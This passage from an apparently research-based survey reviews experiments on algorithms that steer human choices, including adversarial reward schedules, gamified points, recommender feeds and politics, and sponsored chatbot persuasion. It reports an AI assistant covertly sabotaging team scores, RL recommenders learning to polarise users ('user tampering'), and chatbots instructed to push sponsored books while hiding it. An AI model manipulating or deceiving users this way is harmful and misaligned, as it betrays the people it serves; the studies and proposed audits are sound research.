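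Dezfouli and colleagues tried the method on the task from the Choice Engineering Competition. They trained the first network on the choices of 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target 70% of the time. That is almost the same rate as for RaCaS, although the two programs were never tested in the same experiment.

The adversary had also learned similar tactics. It rewarded the target choice several times early on and only occasionally after that, and it used up the other option's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that option. Some simulated people tended to return to the target after trying the other option and getting no reward. The adversary learned to place a reward on the other option immediately after such a try, when they had probably switched back to the target.

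In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common signal and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the signals, and it had no information about how the person was doing. It placed more of the rare signals towards the end, when people make more mistakes. On average, participants made 11.7 errors in 350 rounds, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

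The third task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round a human investor received 20 units and could send some to the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the adversary decided how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version of the adversary to earn as much as possible for itself. It repaid generously at first, which encouraged people to invest, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a program that repaid at random. The contract described earlier, which pays a worker well for half the rounds and then stops, exploits learning in the same way.

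They trained another version to make both players' total earnings as equal as possible, and it left a smaller gap in earnings than either random repayment or the selfish version. The two versions used the same method and the same data about people, and differed only in their aim.

These adversaries also depend on a good model of people. The adversary in the first task reached 76.4% against the simulated people it had trained on, about 6 percentage points more than against real people. It reached only 55.2% against a Q-learning program.

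*Learning to Lie* (2025) tested a related method on teams of people with an AI assistant. The assistant behaved normally for 10 rounds, then tried to lower the team's score for 15 rounds. In 13 teams, the assistant used a model learned from data and reduced scores significantly below the level predicted from the first 10 rounds. In 12 other teams, it used a hand-built psychological model and had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. The learned model did significantly more damage, but with so few teams the size of the difference is uncertain.

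### Detecting a steering schedule

An outsider can learn little from a few of the rewards, because an honest schedule will sometimes produce a run of bad luck too. George, Iyer and colleagues proposed looking at changes in the user's behaviour instead in *Attractor Inversion* (2026). They fit a neural network with only four internal units to a person's record of choices and rewards. They then calculate the fixed point, which is where the person's preference would settle if the person kept choosing an option and never got a reward.

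In the two-option task, the fixed point was −0.24 under ordinary rewards and +1.11 under the adversary's. If these figures are on the same scale as the choice model, people would settle into choosing the unrewarded option about 44% of the time under ordinary rewards and about 75% of the time after steering. George and colleagues suggest that auditors calculate the fixed point for each user of a real system and flag those who have drifted outside the normal range.

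Such an audit needs a record of how people behave when nobody is steering them. An experimenter can collect one, but for a commercial app only the operator may have the data, and the app may always have steered its users. A change in the fixed point also doesn't prove that anyone intended it. For example, a user might keep returning to a shop after several disappointing visits because it used to be excellent.

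The same calculation could help an operator target the most susceptible users or help an auditor protect them. George and colleagues found that people's fixed points under ordinary rewards predicted how susceptible they would be, with a correlation of −0.60. The roughly 36% of people who resisted the adversary had been close to indifferent at the start.

### Points that make the best long-run choice attractive now

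People often put off things they want to have done because the effort comes now and the benefit later. An algorithm can help by calculating how many points to award for each step. *Helping people make better decisions using optimal gamification* connected the points and levels in apps to reward shaping, a technique that speeds up machine learning by adding intermediate rewards. Reward shaping came up earlier as a way for an operator to spend a budget on bonuses that serve its own goals, but here the designer wants bonuses that make the user's own best plan easier to follow.

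Suppose someone can either start writing a report or browse the web. Starting takes 5 units of effort now but leads to a situation worth 20. Browsing gives 2 units of pleasure but leads to a situation worth 0, because the time for the report has passed. In the long run, starting is worth −5 + 20 = 15 and browsing is worth 2, so the present situation is worth 15 to someone who chooses well. A person who considers only the next few minutes compares −5 with 2 and browses.

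The app now awards points equal to the value of the next situation minus the value of the present one.

| Action | Immediate payoff | Points | Total now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the report | −5 | 20 − 15 = 5 | 0 |
| Browse | 2 | 0 − 15 = −15 | −13 |

Even for someone who never looks ahead, starting is now better by 13, the same as the difference between the two long-run values. The person no longer has to plan, because the app has included the future consequences in the immediate score.

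The points leave the best overall plan unchanged because they add up to the same total on both routes. When the person finishes the report and collects the 20, no further benefit lies ahead, so the app takes away 20 points. Both routes therefore end with a net loss of 15 points. People also can't collect points by going in circles. If they start the report, abandon it and return to the original situation, they gain 5 points and then lose 5. Many ordinary reward systems lack this protection. If an app gives 5 points for every completed task, a user can split one task into ten and collect 50.

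In an early test, people planned flights in a game where the best route began with a large loss. The median player lost about 19 points per trial without help and gained 5 with computed bonuses. A rule-of-thumb bonus for moving towards the most profitable city made no significant difference.

Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Gamification of Behavior Change*, tested computed points as an incentive for a daily habit. They recruited over 130 people online, who each chose a daily moment, such as the first bite of lunch, to drink some water. A chatbot asked every day whether they had done it. For one group, it also added or subtracted points, in amounts based on an estimate of how strong the habit already was. Someone who had drunk the water on two of the previous seven days earned 9 points for doing it and lost 4 for missing it. As the habit grew stronger, the reward shrank and the penalty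 increased.

| Group | Average days with the water, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Reminders, praise and points | 14.7 |
| Reminders and praise | 11.6 |
| Daily question only | 11.6 |

In the choice model, the points were worth about 0.63 units, close to the 0.67 for the Calgary payment to electric-car drivers, even though the points couldn't buy anything. Reminders and praise alone made no detectable difference. But the figures come from what participants told the chatbot, and those in the points group had a small reason to report success on days they had forgotten. Once the points stopped, all three groups reported drinking the water about equally often.

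The designer also has to know what each situation is worth to the user. Lieder and colleagues could choose a simple model of one habit, but an app that manages a person's whole day needs a value for a finished report, an evening with friends and an hour of sleep. An operator that earns money from browsing could enter a value of 30 for the situation that browsing leads to. The same formula then gives −17 for starting the report and 0 for browsing, so a short-sighted user who follows the app's scores will browse.

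### Learned rules for sharing money

Some researchers have let the people affected decide what counts as a good result. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave players in groups of four unequal sums. Each player decided how much to put into a common fund, which then grew and was shared out according to a rule. The researchers trained networks to imitate human players, including how they voted on rules, and then trained another program to find a rule that would win the most votes.

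The program learned a rule that based each player's return on how much they contributed relative to their starting sum. Players who put in most of a small sum did well, while those who put in less than about half of theirs got almost nothing back. When new groups played under this rule and under human-designed rules, such as equal shares for everybody, a majority voted for the learned one.

A later DeepMind study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, used a shared resource that could run out. In each round, a program gave players part of the resource, and they decided how much to return. Whatever they returned grew, so the resource lasted only if enough people gave something back. The program learned to be more generous when there was plenty, and to give less for a while to players who had kept everything. Players ended up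 with more in total, and more equal shares, than under the simpler rules tested. The researchers then wrote a similar rule that people could understand, and players preferred it to the original.

These programs steered people much as the selfish trustee did, by rewarding some actions more than others, but with a different aim. The program in the first study succeeded only if players voted for its rule after experiencing it, which gave them some protection against a rule that served somebody else. A majority can still vote for a rule that treats a minority badly, and customers of a commercial app rarely get to vote on its rules.

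### From short games to daily life

In these games the operator controlled almost everything participants could learn. Someone choosing between two squares on a screen can't ask a friend about the other square or read a review of it, as they could with two restaurants. Ride-hailing is closer to the experiments, because drivers see only the trips the app offers them. A program could in principle offer good trips in a pattern that keeps drivers working, and withhold them after a driver refuses one. None of the studies of covert reward schedules tested this in a real app, and drivers can share information or switch to a rival. Dezfouli, who worked at the Australian science agency CSIRO, described the 2020 research as "theoretical" but with potentially staggering implications in a statement by the agency (CSIRO, 2021).

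Participants also had little reason to explore more carefully, because those who stuck to RaCaS's target gave up only about three cents. A driver who loses £20 a week has a much stronger reason to look for an explanation, but weather, traffic and time of day also affect the driver's offers, which makes a pattern harder to see.

Commercial operators have some advantages over the experimenters. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest repeating their procedure, so that each test on people provides data to improve the model. A company with millions of users could do this continuously. It could also reduce errors from using the wrong model by fitting a separate one to each user, although people's circumstances change in ways that a record of past choices doesn't capture.

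Success is harder to measure when these methods are used for the user's benefit. A program meant to increase purchases can learn from every sale, but an operator that wants to help someone live well has to find out what that person will value years from now. The closest available measurements, such as a daily "yes" to a chatbot, may be poor substitutes. In the experiments with points and votes, participants had accepted the goals or could judge them within the game. A scheduling assistant using the same methods would first have to ask its users what they want, and keep asking as their answers change.

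## Do recommender systems change what people do and believe?

Billions of people use recommender systems. Randomised experiments on real platforms show that these systems have clear effects on what people click and how long they stay. The effects on political opinion are smaller and depend heavily on what researchers changed in the feed.

### How a feed puts posts in order

A platform has far more posts than anyone could read, so it first narrows them down to a few hundred candidates, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. A model then predicts how likely the user is to like, comment on or share each one, mainly from how similar users reacted to similar posts. The system multiplies each probability by a weight chosen by engineers, adds up the results for each post and shows the posts with the highest totals first.

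The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes code that follows these steps. X (2026) says its "For You" feed takes candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform. A model adapted from the language model Grok then predicts how the user will react to each post.

Suppose a feed is choosing among three posts and gives 1 point for a like, 2 for a comment and 4 for a share. If one of the posts, a friend's photo, is expected to get 20 likes, 2 comments and 1 share per hundred viewings (invented figures), it scores 20 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 28 points.

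| Post | Like | Comment | Share | Score if a comment is worth 2 | Score if a comment is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 1% | 28 | 34 |
| Report on a local election | 8% | 1% | 4% | 26 | 29 |
| Insult aimed at a politician | 5% | 6% | 2% | 25 | 43 |

Raising the weight on comments from 2 to 5 moves the insult from last place to first, even though the posts and the user stay the same. The insult ranks first whenever a comment is worth more than 2.75 points.

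In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by a weighted score it called "meaningful social interactions", to show people more from friends and family and less from brands and the media. According to the Knight essay, posts that provoked outrage and division gained reach instead.

A single ranking weight can influence the people who make posts as well as those who read them, because ranking rewards creators with attention. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and sexualised preview images became common. It then switched to expected viewing time, which gives creators a reason to keep people watching. The Knight essay also describes American politicians becoming less civil because their uncivil posts got more attention.

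On TikTok, an account's most viewed video gets on average 64 times as many views as its median one, so creators have a strong reason to copy whatever last did well. A small change in ranking can also greatly change a post's reach. In a simulation in the Knight essay, making people 10% less likely to see a post hardly changed how far it spread, but making them 20% less likely cut its reach tenfold. This is probably because a post keeps spreading only while each person who shares it leads, on average, at least one other person to share it.

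### Clicks, purchases and time

People click more on whatever is at the top of a list, which could be because of its position or because a good ranking puts the best matches there. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, separated the two explanations using an experiment by the travel site Expedia. Some people searching for a hotel saw Expedia's usual ranking, while others saw the hotels in random order. The data cover 166,036 searches over eight months.

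When Expedia listed hotels in random order, people were more likely to click on those near the top. But once they had clicked on a hotel, its position didn't affect whether they booked it. Under Expedia's own ranking, position seemed to affect bookings too, but only because the better matches were higher up.

A hotel's position in search results seems to matter because looking further down the list takes effort. Expedia sometimes inserted an advertisement for an unnamed discount hotel, which pushed the hotels below it down a place. People clicked on those hotels less, although nothing else about them had changed. The later journal version of *The Power of Rankings* estimates that each position is worth $1.92 on average, while some earlier studies without random rankings estimated as much as $35.

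If each one-place drop has the same effect, moving a hotel down ten places is like adding about $19 to the cost of considering it. Travel sites earn commissions of roughly 10% to 25% on hotels, according to Ursu. On a $140 room, the gap between those rates is $21, so a site could gain by putting the hotel that pays the higher commission at the top.

A ranking can also save users effort. Ursu's 2016 version estimated that listing hotels by their expected value to the customer would be worth $28.69 to the average user, about a fifth of the price of a booking, and would raise the site's revenue by up to 4.6%. *Examining the Impact of Ranking on Consumer Behavior and Search Engine Revenue* combined data from about a million sessions on the travel site Travelocity with randomised experiments, and also found that ranking by value to the customer can raise revenue significantly. The site and its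 users therefore both benefit from a good ranking, though their interests can diverge when hotels pay different commissions.

Users mainly give social media platforms their time. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned some volunteers on Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, from late September to late December 2020. People who kept the usual feed, which ranks posts by predicted reactions, spent 73% more time a day than the average monthly user, compared with 37% more for those with the chronological feed, according to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The usual ranking therefore kept people on the platform about a quarter longer than the chronological feed did.

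Some of that time came from rival platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that people with the chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. If only one platform gave up ranking, it would lose part of its audience to platforms that kept it.

People may spend longer on a feed without being more satisfied with it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the platform's engagement-based ranking selected for them. Ranking tweets by users' stated preferences reduced angry and partisan content, but may also have shown users more of what they already agreed with.

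### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

The trial by Guess and colleagues was one of several that academics ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US presidential election. On Facebook, the chronological feed increased the political content people saw by 15% and content from untrustworthy sources by 69%, and reduced uncivil posts by 43%. Yet after three months, the researchers found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

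Another trial removed reshared posts from participants' feeds. Political news in the feeds fell by more than half, and participants knew less about the news, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

The remaining feed experiment tested the idea of an echo chamber, in which people hear mostly from their own side. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users. For a random group, Facebook lowered the ranking of everything from friends, pages and groups that its software classified as sharing the user's politics. This cut the share of the feed from like-minded sources from 54% to 36%, or from 143 posts seen on a typical day to 92.

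This had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other). Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of 0.12 would move the average person from the 50th to about the 55th percentile of the comparison group.

The ranking could change what people saw more easily than what they responded to. Users saw fewer posts from like-minded sources but were more likely to react to those they did see. They also saw more posts from the other side and were less likely to react to each one.

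Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, question the comparison used in the Meta trials. Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, so the comparison group had an unusually cautious version of the algorithm for part of the trial. Using separate data, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of news views during this period.

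That could explain much of why the ranked feed contained less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. It may also have hidden an effect on attitudes, if the ordinary algorithm is more polarising than the emergency one. But the dates of the changes and the trial don't match exactly, and outsiders don't know what most of the 63 changes did.

Another objection concerns Meta's role in the research. Iyer quotes Michael Wagner, the academic who monitored the collaboration, as saying that Meta set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Wagner still called the studies rigorous and carefully checked. The academic researchers had the final say over the text, and Meta could not block publication.

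### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta trials mostly removed or weakened an algorithm that people had been using for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people start using one. X let users choose between a chronological and an algorithmic feed, so the researchers could run the experiment without the company's help.

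They recruited American users through the survey firm YouGov in the summer of 2023 and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 24% had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 76% the algorithmic one. This created two experiments, one that tested turning the algorithm on and one that tested turning it off. The table shows the difference between those who switched and those who stayed, in percentage points.

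| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Republican-leaning issues, such as inflation and crime, among a person's priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Only the effects in the first column are statistically significant. The first figure means that the average share of Republican-leaning priorities rose from 37.8% to 42.5%, an increase of 4.7 points (confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). In the choice model used throughout, that is about 0.2 units, roughly twice the average effect of the nudge units' interventions.

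On an index of all the policy and news questions, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching off did not reverse this, and the index rose by a further but statistically insignificant 0.02. A small sample doesn't explain the lack of an effect, because the group that switched off was three times the size of the group that switched on.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed posts from political activists 27% more often than the chronological feed did, and posts from news organisations 58% less often. It showed conservative posts about 20% more often and liberal posts about 3% more often. People who switched the algorithm on began following more conservative activists. They would still see those activists' posts after returning to a chronological feed, which shows everything from the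 accounts a person follows.

Following an account therefore works like a default, because it takes one tap and the posts keep coming until the person unfollows. Inertia seems to keep people following accounts, just as it kept people in the programme after they had joined in the Californian car-charging trial described earlier. Someone who switches off X's algorithm stops getting new suggestions but still follows the accounts they found through the old ones.

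The researchers checked this by comparing the chronological feeds that both groups would have seen at the end of the experiment. The feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. The exact figure is uncertain because only 599 people supplied feed data at that stage, but the difference shows how an algorithm could go on affecting someone who no longer uses it.

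People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from those who accept the algorithmic one, and so might respond differently to the same switch. Those who chose the chronological feed were slightly older and more often had a college degree. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out unmeasured ones, such as a stronger wish for control.

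The effects appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly changed, although their feeds also became somewhat more conservative. Over the seven weeks, neither switch changed which party people supported or how they felt about the other side, so the feeds seem to have influenced opinions on current issues more than political loyalty.

### Changing which posts people see

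In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how often people saw hostile political posts, rather than switching a whole algorithm. They recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension that could reorder the feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperating with the other side. A post with at least four counted as hostile.

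The ten-day experiment left the feed unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension pushed hostile posts down for some people and added them for others. Each version had its own comparison group. Pushing the posts down cut exposure to them by 91%, while adding them raised it by 23%.

The researchers then asked people how warmly they felt towards the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each change is about as large as three years of the recent rise in hostility between American parties. Both margins of error almost reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. The two effects do go in opposite directions, which is reassuring.

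Participants probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because 74% said they hadn't noticed any effect of the extension. But the survey took place the day after the experiment, so it doesn't show how long the change lasts. Effects on anger and sadness appeared while people were scrolling but had disappeared by the time of the survey.

The largest test of alternative rankings is Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Researchers submitted designs to a competition, and the organisers tested three of them alongside two of their own. The experiment ran on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 presidential election, with 9,386 participants. A browser extension gave each person either the platform's usual ranking or one of these five:

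- **Uprank Bridging** moves up posts that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also moves down insults and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaces political posts with ones in which people take positions unusual for their party.
- **Diverse Approval** replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
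- **Add News** inserts articles from 95 credible news sources with a range of political views.

Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On the 100-degree scale, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The effect equals about 0.05 units in the choice model, roughly half the nudge units' average. Add News and the version that also moved toxic posts down had the largest effects, at 0.044 and 0.042, and only these two were significant on their own.

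The evidence for this small effect is not especially strong. The effect was significant at the usual 5% level, but polarisation was one of ten main outcomes. With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one passing that test. But all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and the result is consistent with Piccardi and colleagues' finding. The experiment found no change in support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news.

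Daily use changed little, falling by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit and rising by 19 seconds on X. Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, most clearly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which replaced posts people might have liked with ones from accounts they didn't follow. An operator that wants to reduce hostility may therefore have to give people a feed they enjoy a little less.

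The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that the effects would be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking itself. The extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. People who are less polarised also share less polarising material with their friends. Creators might change what they write to suit the new ranking, but this could also weaken the effects, because some would learn to make hostile posts that score well as "bridging".

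### Why Facebook and X gave different answers

The results on X help explain why switching to a chronological feed changed so little on Facebook. Like the people on X who switched the algorithm off, participants in the Meta trials had already been using the ranked feed for some time. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had disclosed thousands of the company's internal documents, similarly objected that by autumn 2020, thousands of users had already joined huge groups whose posts would flood a chronological feed (Stars and Stripes, 2023).

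Old follows can't also explain the echo-chamber result, because in that trial Facebook pushed down posts from friends, pages and groups that people had already chosen. The type of content may matter more there. Nyhan and colleagues selected posts by who had written them, and only about 7% of the posts the median user saw were about politics. The change reduced uncivil posts by only about a tenth, from 3.15% of the feed to 2.81%. Piccardi and colleagues selected posts by what was in them and removed nine tenths of the hostile ones, in feeds where about a third of posts concerned politics or social issues.

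This suggests that hostility towards the other side affects people's feelings more than hearing mostly from their own side does. It also fits the increase in warmth that Piccardi and colleagues found when their extension pushed hostile posts out of sight. A chronological feed still shows such posts when they come from accounts the user follows.

Nyhan and colleagues could have detected a change in affective polarisation of 0.019 standard deviations, smaller than the one in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, so the size of the Meta trials doesn't explain the difference. But their trial measured only how one change affected individual users over three months. It couldn't measure the effects of previous years of Facebook use or of changing everyone's feed at once. Most participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which affected what those friends saw and shared.

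The two platforms also had different owners, users and political climates, and either owner could change the algorithm during an experiment. The Meta trials ran during a presidential election, when many people had presumably made up their minds. But in both the X experiments and the Meta trials, switching the whole algorithm didn't affect how people felt about the other party.

Leaving social media also seems to affect people's political views. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. In another, during the 2020 election, deactivation seemed to reduce support for Trump, though the effect didn't meet the researchers' own threshold for significance. Unlike switching to a chronological feed, leaving removes the posts from every account a person follows.

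A better test of the explanation would be to give new users either a ranked or a chronological feed before they follow anyone. If the feed has its effect by changing which accounts people follow, the two groups should become different and remain so even after everyone gets the same feed.

### Systems trained for the long run

The ranking described so far scores each post by the reaction it is likely to get now. An operator can instead train a system to maximise clicks or viewing time over months. This can be done with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward in total. Such training can reward the program for choosing posts that change users in ways that make them click or watch more later.

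Suppose, with invented figures, that a user clicks on 30% of varied articles and 20% of partisan ones. After seeing ten partisan articles, the user develops a taste for them and clicks on 50%. A system trained to maximise only the next click shows varied articles, which bring in 30 clicks over 100 recommendations. Showing only partisan articles brings in 47 clicks, 2 from the first ten articles and 45 from the other ninety. The two approaches are level after 15 recommendations, so a system trained to maximise clicks over more than 15 will show partisan articles and change the user's taste.

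A recommender system can also improve its results by making users more predictable. If someone wants sport on some days and politics on others, the system often recommends the wrong one. If it can get them to care only about politics, it will be right more often without getting any better at prediction. According to the Knight essay, users on most platforms react to fewer than 1% of recommended posts, so there is plenty of room for such a gain.

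David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that a system can acquire an incentive to change its users without its designers noticing. Training a program only to predict the next click doesn't reward it for changing users. But if designers run several versions and keep those that score best over time, they may select versions that have made their users easier to please. In a simulated recommender system, adding this kind of selection changed the users more. Ordinary product testing could have the same effect, because a company that keeps whichever ranking raises use over several weeks doesn't usually check whether the ranking improved or the users changed.

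Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh use the term "user tampering" for cases where a recommender system appears to change users' views deliberately. In their simulation of political recommendations, a standard reinforcement-learning program learned to polarise users with its early recommendations and then show them posts that suited their new views. No one had programmed it to polarise users, but it had learned that polarised users clicked more reliably.

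In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues used records of past behaviour to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender system would change people's preferences. They then penalised the system for moving preferences outside a range that the designers considered safe. In their simulations, this prevented manipulative changes while still producing engagement. However, somebody has to decide which changes are safe, and people's tastes would change even without a recommender system.

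### From simulated users to real ones

Researchers wrote the rules for how users change in these simulations, just as the example above assumes that partisan articles create a taste for more of them. The simulations therefore show that a program will find and use such a strategy if one exists, but not that real users change in the required way, or enough to make the early losses worthwhile.

The experiments on X support one part of the argument, that what an algorithm shows people can change whom they follow and what they think about current issues. The change in whom they follow can last after the algorithm is switched off. But nobody has shown that X's system chose those posts because they would change people. It may have chosen posts that got many reactions, and the changes in follows and opinions may have been side effects.

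Less evidence supports the idea that polarised users are more profitable. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Changing the number of hostile posts also had no measurable effect on how long people used X. Studies that Gauthier and colleagues cite found little evidence that the algorithms of YouTube and Google's search engine trap people in a narrow range of views.

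Real recommender systems may also be worse at changing their users than simulated ones. Four of the five rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge appeared to increase time spent on X. If X's own ranking had been maximising that time, most changes made by outsiders should have reduced it. X may have been optimising for something else, such as replies or advertising revenue, but a system that misses easy gains in viewing time is unlikely to be reshaping its users precisely. A more capable system trained directly on long-run use might be better at this.

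None of these field experiments measured whether users became easier to predict. A platform could find out by giving one random group a ranking trained for the next click and another a ranking trained for total use over six months, then showing both groups the same varied feed and comparing how narrow and predictable their choices had become. Outside researchers would need the platform's data to do this, and access has been getting worse. Bagchi and colleagues noted in 2024 that the Facebook dataset they used had not been updated since 2022.

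## What happens when an AI assistant serves someone other than its user?

An AI assistant can not only move a product up a list, as a recommender system does, but also argue for the product or buy it for the user. Companies have begun to earn money from this ability. OpenAI started testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026). The amount of influence an operator gains depends on whether the assistant only advises or also makes the choice.

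### An experiment with sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The readers expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers' software randomly marked a fifth of the books in each set of results as sponsored, and only one group knew about it.

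| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| At the top of a search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| From a chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| From a chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

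Someone picking at random would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time, so placing these books at the top of the search page barely increased how often people chose them. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference either. Instructing the chatbot to persuade people did change their choices, raising the share who chose a sponsored book from 26.8% to 61.2%. This is an effect of about 1.5 units in the choice model, compared with 1.2 for the chatbots that promoted a dominated fund. The five models were about equally effective.

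To measure detection, the researchers asked people whether they noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system favoured. Those who noticed none scored zero, and the others scored the share of their guesses that were right. When the chatbot persuaded openly, only 22% noticed any bias, but their guesses were 80% accurate. When it hid its aim, 15% noticed. Most people therefore failed because they never suspected bias, not because the promoted books were hard to pick out.

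The chatbots rarely lied. They wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they more often linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes. They attached more caveats to the other books, or described them flatly. Conversations with more of these caveats and flat descriptions were the most likely to end in a sponsored choice. That is only a correlation, since the chatbots chose their own tactics and may have pushed harder with some readers than with others. If these tactics did influence choices, that would help explain why so few people noticed, because readers know to discount gushing praise but take a dull description as a sign that the book is dull.

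### Why labels did so little

The labels and warning lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points. This difference could be due to chance, since the published margins of error allow for a true reduction of anywhere from zero to about 12 points. The labelled group also took part two to three weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. Even a 12-point reduction would leave the persuasive chatbot more than 20 points ahead of the neutral one.

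Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. A label on a search result separates the advert from the rest of the page. In a conversation, the same chatbot also describes the unsponsored books, and a label on one book doesn't show that the description of the next is unfair. However, this group's low score for spotting bias may partly reflect the question, because some people may not have regarded an openly labelled promotion as bias.

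Noticing an AI assistant's steering may not protect people much. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had participants discuss two products with a GPT-4 shopping assistant and then make a hypothetical purchase. They instructed the assistant to favour one product subtly and not to lie. About 36% of people would have chosen differently if it had favoured the other one. The effect was 45 percentage points among people who didn't notice the steering and 30 points among those who did.

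In that experiment 61% noticed, far more than in the book experiment. An assistant that keeps returning to one product is easy to notice when there are only two. The two surveys also asked about it differently, so the figures don't show that newer models are better at hiding their aims.

### Did the readers lose anything?

After choosing a book, each reader in the experiment could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots genuinely convinced readers, because people who had merely given in would have been more likely to take the dollar.

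A simpler explanation is that the sponsored books were just as good. The software chose them at random from results that matched the reader's request, and the whole catalogue came from crowd-sourced lists of the decade's best books. A reader loses little when one of these is swapped for another, whether or not the chatbot has persuaded them. The $1 offer also misses some losses in value. Someone who would have valued their own choice at $6 but values the sponsored book at $3 would keep either one rather than take the $1.

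Most readers didn't value their chosen book highly. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two thirds of readers preferred a dollar to the book. This may partly explain why the chatbots could change their choices so easily. People may defend a choice of laptop or mortgage more firmly.

The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can redirect choices among similar products, but it can't show that this is harmless when the sponsor's product is worse. A seller with a high profit margin can afford to pay more for promotion, and a high margin often means a high price.

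The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. The share of participants keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it, and hardly changed in the search group. Those who changed their minds may have resented the manipulation or realised that the description that had persuaded them was unreliable.

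In an article for ProMarket, Zac and Gal describe giving 265 people €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and letting them keep what they didn't spend. One group used ordinary search, two others had help from ChatGPT or Gemini, and a fourth used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer people towards more expensive items. All three AI groups spent more than the search group. The steered group spent over €1 more on average, and its purchases had no better customer ratings.

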